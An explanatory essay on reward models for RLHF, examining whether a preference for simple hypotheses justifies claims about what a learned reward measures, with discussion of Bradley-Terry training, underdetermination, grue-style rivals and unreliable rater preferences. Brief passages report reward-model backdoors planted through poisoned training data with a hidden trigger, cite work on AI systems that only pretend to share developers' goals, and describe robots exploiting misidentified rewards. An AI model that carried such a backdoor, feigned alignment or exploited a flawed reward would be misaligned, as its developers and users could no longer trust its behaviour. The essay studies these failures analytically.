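# Does a preference for simple hypotheses justify inferences about what a learned reward model measures?

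## Reward models, evaluation scores and the argument from simplicity

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers people are likely to prefer. Developers of AI chatbots use these scores because most of what they want from an answer, such as helpfulness or honesty, can't be checked with a formula. They collect human judgments of particular answers, fit a network to those judgments, and use the network's scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

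A reward model's agreement with people on most of the answers tried so far does not by itself show that it measures quality. People who draw that conclusion usually also assume, often without saying so, that quality is the simplest thing the scores could be following and is therefore probably what they follow. Philosophers have long argued about this kind of inference, mostly using examples from planetary motion and curve fitting, and it is not obvious how much of that debate applies to a large neural network.

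### From pairs of answers to a score

A reward model is trained on a set of comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one, usually without giving a grade or a reason. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of item 1 beating item 2 is the strength of item 1 divided by the sum of the two strengths. If r is the logarithm of the strength, the formula for a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂ becomes

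P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by 1 point has about a 73% chance, one that leads by 2 points about 88%, and one that leads by 3 points about 95%.

The network that supplies r usually starts out as a language model. Engineers add a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, then train the network on the comparisons. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic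 regression on reward differences. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the loss. A score of 7 therefore means nothing on its own, and the textbook warns against treating a reward model as "an absolute measurement device".

The word "quality" appears nowhere in this procedure. The loss depends on which answer the rater chose and on nothing else about the answers.

Developers then use the scores in two main ways. They can generate several answers, say sixteen, and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). Or they can train the chatbot itself to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result of such training: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is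 the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, if one answer scores half a point above another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by nearly 150, so a small error in the score can greatly change what the chatbot writes.

Evaluation scores closely resemble reward-model scores. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that an evaluation metric also takes a model's output and judges how good it is. Metrics tend to cover narrower tasks than reward models, and people use them to monitor systems rather than train them. Benchmarks add up such judgments over many test items. In *RewardBench 2*, which tests reward models, the model scores four answers to each prompt. Only one answer is right in most domains, so guessing earns 25%; the best model in the original results averaged 84.1%. People then assume that a column labeled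 "safety" or "math" measures that property, much as they assume that a reward measures quality. This raises the question of what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is named after.

### Predicting, correlating, measuring

"The reward model works" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the next.

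The weakest claim is that the score predicts past choices. Developers check this by counting how often the chosen answer got the higher score, preferably on pairs they kept out of training. A good result shows that the network has picked up something about how these raters choose, but the raters may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that a rater may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a false answer.

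A stronger claim is that the score correlates with quality on the tested cases. Supporting it requires a check on quality that doesn't rely on the same raters, such as a math problem with a known solution. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide roughly this kind of evidence in *RewardBench 2*. They had each of 113 reward models pick the best of sixteen answers to prompts from seven standard tests, then compared the results with the models' scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The correlation was strong, at 0.87, but all the candidate answers came from a single language model.

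The strongest claim is that the score measures quality, meaning that it depends on quality and would continue to track it if other properties of the answers varied. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) similarly argue in *The concept of validity* that a psychological test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A correlation between the scores and the attribute is not enough. For example, children's height correlates with the size of their vocabulary, but measuring their height would not show whether a reading lesson had worked.

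The strongest claim matters because developers use reward models on answers that differ from those in the training pairs. The standard mathematical guarantees for machine learning assume that training cases and new cases come independently from the same source, in the same proportions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, observes that even where this assumption is reasonable during learning, a change in the cases at the point of use (distribution shift) threatens the guarantees. Developers partly cause this shift themselves, because training a chatbot against the reward model's score moves its answers towards whatever kinds of answers score highly.

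Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if a reward model's average error is low enough, a chatbot trained on it cannot do too badly by the true standard. How low the error must be depends on the rarest cases in the data, and for any fixed level of error, a bad outcome remains possible on some realistic data sets. In a blog post about the paper, Lukas (2025) gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If such answers made up one in 10,000 of those in the data, a reward model could misjudge all of them with little effect on its overall accuracy, yet training could steer the chatbot to them. The analysis covers the worst case, as Lukas says, and deep learning often does better.

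Malik and colleagues saw a milder version of this in practice when they trained chatbots with 17 different reward models. Some reward models that had scored near the top of the benchmark barely improved the chatbot, particularly when the two were built from different base models or the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts. They conclude that accuracy on the benchmark is necessary for good training but "not sufficient".

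If we know only that a score predicted past choices, or correlated with quality on past cases, we can apply it to new cases only by also assuming that whatever produced the agreement is still in place. The claim that the score measures quality already includes that assumption, though only within some range. A thermometer measures temperature only within a certain range, and a reward model might measure correctness in school arithmetic but not in medicine. Within its range, the measurement claim covers answers unlike those already seen, which claims about past prediction or correlation do not.

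### Correct answers that are also long

A made-up case shows how some of the three claims can be true while others are false. A developer collects 1,000 pairs of answers to factual questions, each with one correct answer and one wrong one. In 980 of the pairs, the correct answer is also longer, because people who know the subject tend to explain more. The rater picks the correct, longer answer in all 980. In the other 20 pairs, the rater picks the correct answer 11 times and the longer one 9 times. After training, the reward model gives the higher score to the rater's choice in every pair.

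The hypothesis that the model rewards correctness matches its ranking in 991 of 1,000 pairs, and the hypothesis that it rewards length matches in 989. The hypothesis that it predicts what this rater will pick matches in all 1,000, but a few careless clicks could produce a lead of about ten pairs. If the developer discards the 20 pairs on which these hypotheses disagree as noise, as people do when they clean data, all three fit perfectly.

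They part company on new pairs:

| New pair | Rewards correctness | Rewards length | Predicts the rater's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer, long wrong one | Short answer scores higher | Long answer scores higher | Depends on whether the rater would spot the error |
| Two correct answers, one of them padded | About equal | Padded answer scores higher | Probably the padded one |
| Equal length, one correct and one wrong | Correct answer scores higher | About equal | The correct one, if the rater knows the subject |

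A chatbot trained on this reward model would learn to be right, to write long answers, or to impress one particular person, depending on what the reward model measures. The example is tidier than real data, but *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists high scores for long answers, regardless of their helpfulness, among the known biases of reward models.

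### The argument, premise by premise

Most people who look at the 1,000 pairs will still say that the model rewards correctness, and if pressed they will probably appeal to some form of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. The principle is old and popular in both science and machine learning, but Sterkenburg says its justification has been elusive in both. Part of the trouble is that it can be either a rule of method, which tells people to try or adopt simple hypotheses first, or a claim about the world, that the truth tends to be simple. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, warns that if "simpler" just means "more probable before the evidence comes in", the razor is true by definition and useless. It is informative only if there is an independent way to tell which hypothesis is simpler, and the simpler ones then turn out to be likelier. In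 an earlier paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2023) defends a narrower version of the razor than the popular one. He argues for preferring simple classes of hypotheses, because they come with better guarantees for learning, but does not argue that the simpler of two individual hypotheses is likelier.

Applied to the example, the argument from simplicity runs as follows.

1. Fit: "the model rewards correctness" agrees with all the observed scores.
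2. Ranking: this hypothesis is simpler than every rival that fits equally well.
3. Truth: among hypotheses that fit equally well, the simplest is the most likely to be true.
4. Reliance: the most likely hypothesis is likely enough for people to rely on it in new cases.

Conclusion: people may rely on the reward model to reward correctness in new cases.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt at least one of its four premises. The first is the easiest to check, once the developer has decided how many mismatches to attribute to noise. The second, which ranks the hypotheses by simplicity, is harder to establish than it looks. A program that recognizes correct answers needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, even though "rewards correctness" is a short phrase in English. A program that counts characters takes one line, so if simplicity means a shorter program,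 the razor favors the hypothesis that the model rewards length. The ranking must also hold against every rival hypothesis, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

The third premise is Occam's razor, read as a claim about what is true. If it were only a rule of method, it would not support the conclusion, because the most sensible hypothesis to try first can still be false.

People tend to overlook the fourth premise. Suppose that, given the evidence, there is a 40% chance that the reward model measures correctness, a 35% chance that it measures the rater's pick and a 25% chance that it measures length. Correctness is the most likely of the three hypotheses, but it still has a 60% chance of being wrong. How probable a hypothesis must be before a developer relies on it also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer who uses the scores to sort draft emails can accept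 a risk of error that would be reckless for medical advice.

### Whose preference for simplicity?

The analyst's preference for simplicity is different from the learner's. The analyst looks at the finished model's scores and chooses the simplest hypothesis about them. The learner's preference is a bias in the training procedure, which tends to produce some functions, often simple ones, rather than others that fit the data equally well. In discussing whether training might produce an AI system that only pretends to share its developers' goals, Carlsmith similarly distinguishes the simplicity of a hypothesis about what training will produce from the simplicity of the algorithm inside the resulting network.

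An analyst who prefers simple hypotheses is following a rule of inference and needs a reason to think it leads to true conclusions, whereas a learner's bias toward simple functions is a fact about a procedure, which people can investigate by training networks and examining the results. The learner's bias could in principle supply the analyst's reason, since if a procedure reliably finds simple functions, simple hypotheses about what it produces are likely to be true. But the analyst would have to count as simple whatever the procedure in fact favors. If it favors counting characters over checking facts, this reasoning supports the hypothesis that the reward model measures length.

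In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of simulated robot movements, one handling a large cube and the other a small one. The labels always favored the large cube. In the cube-pulling task, the large cube was also always red during training, so size and color fitted the labels equally well, just as correctness and length do in the example. Two models trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss, one on readings of the simulation's state and the other on camera images, were both right on 100% of the ordinary test pairs. When the researchers swapped the colors, the first model was still right on 86.7% of pairs, but the second fell to 5.3%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the second model was almost always following color. An analyst who saw only the results from before the swap would have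 had the same perfect record for both models, and so the same simplest hypothesis about what they measured.

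## Different hypotheses that fit the same scores

The two cube-ranking models had identical records on ordinary test pairs, although one mostly followed size and the other color. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and several other combinations. A reward model's record can likewise rule out many hypotheses and still leave several that fit it perfectly.

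Many scoring rules fit the raters' comparisons used to train a reward model, and many descriptions of the trained model fit the scores it produces. An analyst who knows only that the model agrees with its raters faces both problems, because the network could have learned any scoring rule that fits the comparisons.

### Temporary and permanent rivals

Some hypotheses fit the current evidence equally well only until new evidence separates them. Philosophers call this transient underdetermination. If the developer with the 1,000 pairs of factual answers tested the model on 500 new pairs in which the wrong answer was longer, "rewards correctness" and "rewards length" would predict opposite rankings for every new pair. Other hypotheses are permanent rivals, which agree on all possible evidence, or at least on all evidence of the kind in use. If two scoring rules imply the same choice probabilities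 for every possible pair of answers, no number of comparisons will separate them.

More data does not always help, even with temporary rivals. In the example, the correct answer was shorter in 20 of the 1,000 pairs, so a million pairs from the same source would contain about 20,000 such cases, which is plenty. But if the source only produced pairs in which the correct answer was longer, a million pairs would be no better than a thousand. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the general condition for separating the effects of two features, which is that every combination of them must have some chance of appearing in the data. Answers that are both complete and short are one of their examples of a rare combination.

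### Do all theories have rivals?

In *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine reasoned that a theory goes beyond the observations it implies, so another theory could imply the same observations and contradict the first. For example, swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook would produce a book that contradicts the original but predicts the same observations. Quine dismissed such cases as one theory in two vocabularies, and counted theories as real rivals only if no translation could reconcile them. He believed that our overall theory of the world has rivals of this kind, but did not claim to have proved it.

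In 1980, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used a better-known example from Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in a straight line.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in 1991 that two theories that agree on everything testable today may disagree later. New instruments change what people can observe, and theories yield predictions only in combination with background assumptions, which also change. Laudan and Leplin added that evidence can support one theory more than another even when their predictions are the same, because one may follow from a broader theory that has its own support. By the same reasoning, if most reward models examined so far favor long answers, that is a reason to suspect that a new one does too, even if its own scores fit correctness just as well.

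Defenders of Quine's view can answer that it requires only that a theory have some equally well-supported rival at any given time, not always the same one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of science remain unpersuaded because the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical theories. Philip Kitcher responded "give us a rival explanation" to people who raised only the possibility of a rival.

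Kyle Stanford agrees that nobody has shown permanent rivals to be common, but argues that temporary ones are enough of a problem if there is usually one that nobody has thought of. He points to the history of mechanics, which passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and on to modern theories. Much of the evidence available under each earlier theory also supported the later ones, which nobody had yet conceived. He infers that we are probably in the same position today. Critics have questioned this inference, and Stanford concedes that the historical evidence for it is fallible. The inference still matters for the ranking premise, because an analyst can only compare "rewards correctness" with rivals that somebody has proposed.

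### A "grue" reward model

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) how easily one can invent a rival hypothesis. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

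The same trick works on the example reward model. Suppose that no answer in the developer's 1,000 pairs is longer than 500 words, and consider this scoring rule:

- An answer of up to 500 words scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- A longer answer scores its number of words divided by 500.

This rule ranks the answers in the 1,000 pairs exactly as "rewards correctness" does, with the same nine mismatches, and the two would agree on any further pairs of short answers. Under this rule, correctness doesn't affect the score of an answer longer than 500 words, so a wrong answer of 2,000 words scores 4, higher than any short correct one. Training a chatbot on these scores would tend to push its answers past 500 words, where the two hypotheses predict different scores.

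Which hypothesis looks contrived depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Most people will object that the rule is contrived because it needs a cut-off and "rewards correctness" doesn't, but Goodman anticipated this objection. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green".

Another objection is that such rivals raise no special problem. Philosophers can manufacture a rival to any theory by supposing that the world behaves differently when nobody is looking. Kyle Stanford argues that this only repeats the old doubt about whether we know anything at all, and is no more a reason to distrust physics than to distrust one's eyes. This seems right for emeralds, since nobody knows of anything that would tie a gem's color to the date it was first examined. But people have deliberately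 built reward models that behave in a grue-like way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes attacks in which someone tampers with the training data so that the model associates a particular trigger with high reward. Tests that never include the trigger could easily miss the tampering. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces anything similar by accident.

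### What comparisons cannot settle

Some rivals survive every possible comparison. Take any reward function r and add an amount b(x) that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes

σ((r(x, y₁) + b(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + b(x))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

which is what it was before. The amount can be different for every prompt, so each reward function that fits the comparisons has infinitely many equals. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this "more than a technicality". Suppose b(x) is 50 for medical questions and −3 for legal ones, and that the answers would otherwise average 2 points in both fields. The medical answers now average 52 and the legal ones −1, though they are no better.

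Laudan and Leplin's point about instruments applies here. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that the ambiguity disappears if developers train the model on ratings of single answers, such as whether a text is factual, instead of comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that when a model is trained on comparisons, its scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons link. If raters compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, those comparisons don't determine how a good poem should score against a good program.

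Under ideal conditions, b(x) is all that comparisons leave open. Someone who knew the exact chance p that one answer beats another could run the formula backwards:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove a version of this result under two conditions. Every pair of answers must have some chance of being compared, and no hidden factor may affect both which pairs a rater sees and which answers that rater prefers. Neither condition is realistic, since raters see only a tiny share of possible answers and often judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Medical experts, for instance, tend to ask specialized questions and to like technical answers.

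The result also assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula correctly describes how people choose. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if choices also depend on how attentive raters are and what they pick by default, any reward function can fit the same choice probabilities. In that case, comparisons alone cannot separate what raters value from their mistakes.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

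Adding b(x) ruins comparisons between prompts but makes no difference to a developer who only wants the best answer to each prompt. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. Let R* be the true reward function, f(R) the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the result of using R for some purpose. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every reward function R′,

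f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

That is, every reward function that fits the data must give the same result in use.

Best-of-N sampling passes the test for b(x), because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change which score is highest. Training a chatbot also passes. In the formula for its ideal result, e^(r/β) becomes e^((r + b)/β). The extra factor e^(b/β) is the same for all answers to a prompt, so scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 cancels it.

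Combining several reward models can fail the test. As a precaution, a developer might score each answer with two models and keep the lower score. Suppose model A gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, while model B gives them 1 and 2. The lower scores are 1 and 1, a tie. Adding 10 to both of B's scores doesn't change B's ranking, but the lower scores become 2 and 1, so the first answer wins, as in A's ranking. Subtracting 10 makes the second answer win, as in B's ranking. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the training loss to pull each model's scores for a pair of answers toward a sum of zero.

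Whether the ambiguity between length and correctness matters depends on the answers the chatbot writes. Both hypotheses predict the same top-scoring answer if the longest answer to each prompt is always the correct one, but they may predict different ones if the chatbot can write a long wrong answer.

Skalse and colleagues also list the changes to a reward function that would leave each kind of data unchanged. Their setting is more general than chatbots, with an agent, such as a robot, moving through an environment step by step. The reward function gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from a state s, through an action a, to a next state s′. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ, which is below 1.

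Potential shaping is a change that appears repeatedly in the catalogue. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state, with zero for states that end an episode, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step. Over a whole episode, what the agent gains on entering a state cancels what it loses on leaving it, so the total changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If we treat a chatbot's prompt x as the starting state and its whole answer as a single action that ends the episode, then −Φ(x) is b(x).

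| Evidence about the reward | Changes to the reward that leave this evidence the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behavior | New rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | New rewards for steps that no episode reaches; potential shaping with one value of Φ for all starting states |
| Error-free comparisons of whole episodes | At least the changes for noisy comparisons of whole episodes, plus multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
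| Actions of someone who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Any potential shaping; any change that keeps the average reward of each action in each state |
| Actions of a perfect expert who sometimes takes each of the best actions | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

The catalogue assumes unlimited data and a correct model of people's mistakes. Under these assumptions, noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. A rater who never errs always picks the better episode, whether it is slightly better or far better, so the choices reveal only the order. If the errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a pair with a 95% win rate has a gap about three times as large as a pair with a 73% win rate. Estimating these rates takes many judgments of the same pair, but the developer in the example has only one for each.

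In a later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what one can infer about a person's reward function from their actions. For two standard models of imperfect decision-makers, they call the ambiguity "unproblematic" as long as developers use the reward function in the environment where they learned it. All the reward functions that fit the actions then rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

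This guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. Suppose that an action has two possible outcomes, each with a 50% chance. Only the average reward affects behavior, so rewards of 5 and 5 fit the same data as rewards of 5,005 and −4,995. If the odds move to 51 to 49, the average stays at 5 for the first pair but rises to 105 for the second. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function can fit the original data perfectly and be as wrong as their measure allows in the new environment, even if the odds differ in only one state. The proof needs rewards that depend on the outcome of a step. A reward model that scores one finished answer has no such outcomes, so the theorem does not apply directly to chatbots. Skalse and colleagues make a related point that does seem to apply. They write that if an agent can reach very different states in the two environments, the learned reward "will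 mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm".

### Robots with the wrong reward

The mathematics does not establish how often such rival hypotheses cause trouble in practice. Tien, He and colleagues ran an early experiment with simulated robots, reported in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between recordings of robot behavior. They labeled the comparisons using a known formula for the true reward and gave the models all the information needed to recover it. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

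| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Robot's success, learned reward | Robot's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the worse behavior the higher score, so poor training of the robots does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave about 277 points to the robot trained on it and 124 to the robot trained on the true reward.

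In most recordings of the feeding robot, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. On that side, the distance between spoon and mouth equals the spoon's position minus the mouth's, so "make the distance small" and "make the difference small" fit the comparisons about equally well. The reward model had learned to favor a small difference. Behind the patient's head the difference is negative, and therefore smaller, so the model scored moving the spoon there above feeding the patient. Few analysts would have listed the difference hypothesis in advance, which makes this a small example of Kyle Stanford's worry.

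Tien and colleagues chose tasks that exhibit the problem, so their results show that it can be severe, not that it is common. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar looked for it in text, using a data set of chatbot answers graded for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the first grade plus three quarters of the second, then trained reward models on subsets of the data with different correlations between the two grades. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs with the opposite correlation fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. This range of correlations is realistic, since the correlation in the full data set is 0.63. With unlimited data the models could have separated the two qualities, so the ambiguity here came from having limited data.

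In another experiment, the same researchers simulated raters with different aims. Some raters judged helpfulness and mostly saw requests for assistance, while others judged harmlessness and mostly saw attempts to provoke bad behavior. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, all three reward models they tried scored just under 55% on the opposite combinations, such as a helpfulness rater's view of a provocative prompt, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts, so the unmixed data had lacked the comparisons the models needed.

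### Same comparisons, different reward models

A more direct way to look for rival hypotheses is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and see whether they agree. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with T5, a language model from Google. They trained five copies from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of text the model learns from. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy, using different seeds, which made 25 reward models at each size.

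The models had similar accuracy on new pairs like those in their training data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on a summarizing task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different initial training runs each picked the best of sixteen answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, at every size and on both tasks that used human preferences. Some of these disagreements were probably near-ties, but others were more serious, because models from a different initial run gave a model's top picks markedly lower scores. Training a summarizer on one model's scores increased the disagreement, particularly when the penalty for drifting from the summarizer's starting point was weak.

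These models were small by today's standards (the largest had 3 billion weights), but later work supports the same conclusion. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten scoring layers on the same set of about 50,000 pairs. The layers disagreed about individual scores and also about the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which a constant b(x) can't explain. All ten used the same frozen network, so they probably disagreed less than separate networks would. But fitting such a layer to fixed features normally has one best solution, so some of the disagreement may only reflect training that stopped early.

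Reward models with similar overall accuracy can also differ more on individual parts of a test. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), reward models with five different seeds varied by about 0.011 in their overall score on RewardBench 2 but by 0.072 on one part of it, which the paper links to detecting subtle differences. Even models that agree on every test item may base their decisions on different features, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. The paper looks for it by estimating how much each feature contributed to a decision, but warns that differences in these estimates don't prove that the models work differently inside.

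The choice of base model, the language model that developers turn into a reward model, affects scores more systematically than the random seed, whose effects might average out. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped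 narrowing.

It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma, and that many did not close the gap between either of them and a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen. One-word answers are an unusual test, and neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake. But both reward models had learned from the same comparisons, and their values differed because of the text their base models had learned from before any rater was involved.

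The fit premise can therefore be true of many hypotheses at once. The hypothesis that the reward model rewards correctness may agree with every observed score, but so may one about length, one about a rule that changes at 500 words, or one that nobody has thought of. Further tests can rule out some of these, but choosing among the rest requires a reason other than fit. The reason given in the argument from simplicity is that the simplest hypothesis is the most likely to be true.

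## Why a failed test does not show which assumption is wrong

Suppose the developer in the example runs a further test to find out whether the reward model tracks correctness or length. The developer takes 200 correct answers, adds two sentences of padding to each, and has the model score both versions. If the model tracks correctness and not length, the padded versions should score about the same as the originals. Instead, most of them score higher. The higher scores suggest that the model rewards length, but the developer's prediction also relied on other assumptions, and one of those may be false instead.

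### Duhem's argument

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. Let H be the hypothesis under test, that the model tracks correctness and not length. Let A be everything else the developer assumed in making the prediction, and let O be the predicted observation, that padding does not raise the scores. The reasoning then runs:

- H and A together imply O.
- O is false.
- So H and A are not both true.

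A failed test implies that H is false, A is false, or both are, but not which. A is usually a list of auxiliary assumptions, so even a developer who was certain of H would learn only that at least one assumption on the list was false.

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem illustrates the argument with an experiment on polarized light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that such light vibrates parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, two overlapping beams should produce alternating bright and dark bands. He set up the beams, saw no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the light's vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that if brightness depends on potential energy instead, the result is consistent with Neumann's assumption.

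Duhem thought that a physicist with a failing theory is more like a doctor than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to infer the cause from symptoms that affect the whole body.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases in which astronomers guessed which assumption was wrong after a prediction failed. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit.

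Duhem held that scientists eventually use "good sense" to decide which assumption to give up when logic leaves the choice open. Jean-Baptiste Biot, for example, had long defended the theory that light consists of particles, revising it whenever an experiment went against it. He gave it up after Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, though he could have revised it again without contradicting himself. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that scientists do not all reach the same judgment at the same time, which is why their disputes can last so long.

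### What the padding test assumes

The developer's prediction depended on at least three auxiliary assumptions. One is that the edit changed only the length of the answers. But the two extra sentences might also restate the point more clearly or add a true detail, and a model that tracks correctness could well respond to that detail and fail the test. A model could also pass when it should have failed, if the padding made the answers confusing enough to lower their scores and hide a bonus for length.

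Another assumption is that the raters' labels express real preferences. Part of the developer's evidence that people value correctness is that the raters usually picked the correct answer. But suppose the raters often had no opinion and clicked whichever answer looked more substantial. A reward model that favors length would then have fitted its training data well, and the fault would lie in the labels. The developer relies on the raters again when asking them to confirm that the padded answers are no better than the originals.

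The developer also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will use the model on. The model might, for instance, respond to length only when both versions are obviously right, as with simple trivia questions.

Tests also rely on more mundane assumptions, such as that the software does not cut off long answers before scoring them. Tests of chatbots rely on the further assumption that the chatbot was trying to do well.

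### Do raters have the preferences they report?

Survey researchers know that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, Philip Converse found that when researchers asked the same people the same policy questions months apart, many of the answers were close to random. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer from someone without an opinion a non-attitude, and argues that developers of reward models should take this research seriously.

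People can also construct a preference on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. Such a preference may be sincere, but it can change with the wording of the question. For example, people make different choices when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in PRISM, a data set in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which a person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, and four as measurement failures, such as a rater misreading the task. The remaining case looked like a real preference that had not yet settled. One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another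 gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

These figures do not show that 57% of labels are non-attitudes, because the researchers started with cases they already knew were inconsistent. The classification also depends on judgments of which texts give a reader anything to have a preference about.

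A second data set, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. It includes three pairs of differently worded prompts that the researchers judged to mean the same thing. When one person rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by less than 15 points in 70.8%. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the large differences, because the data set excludes people who failed attention checks. Three pairs is a small sample, though, and both data sets contain scores for single items, while reward models usually learn from choices between two answers.

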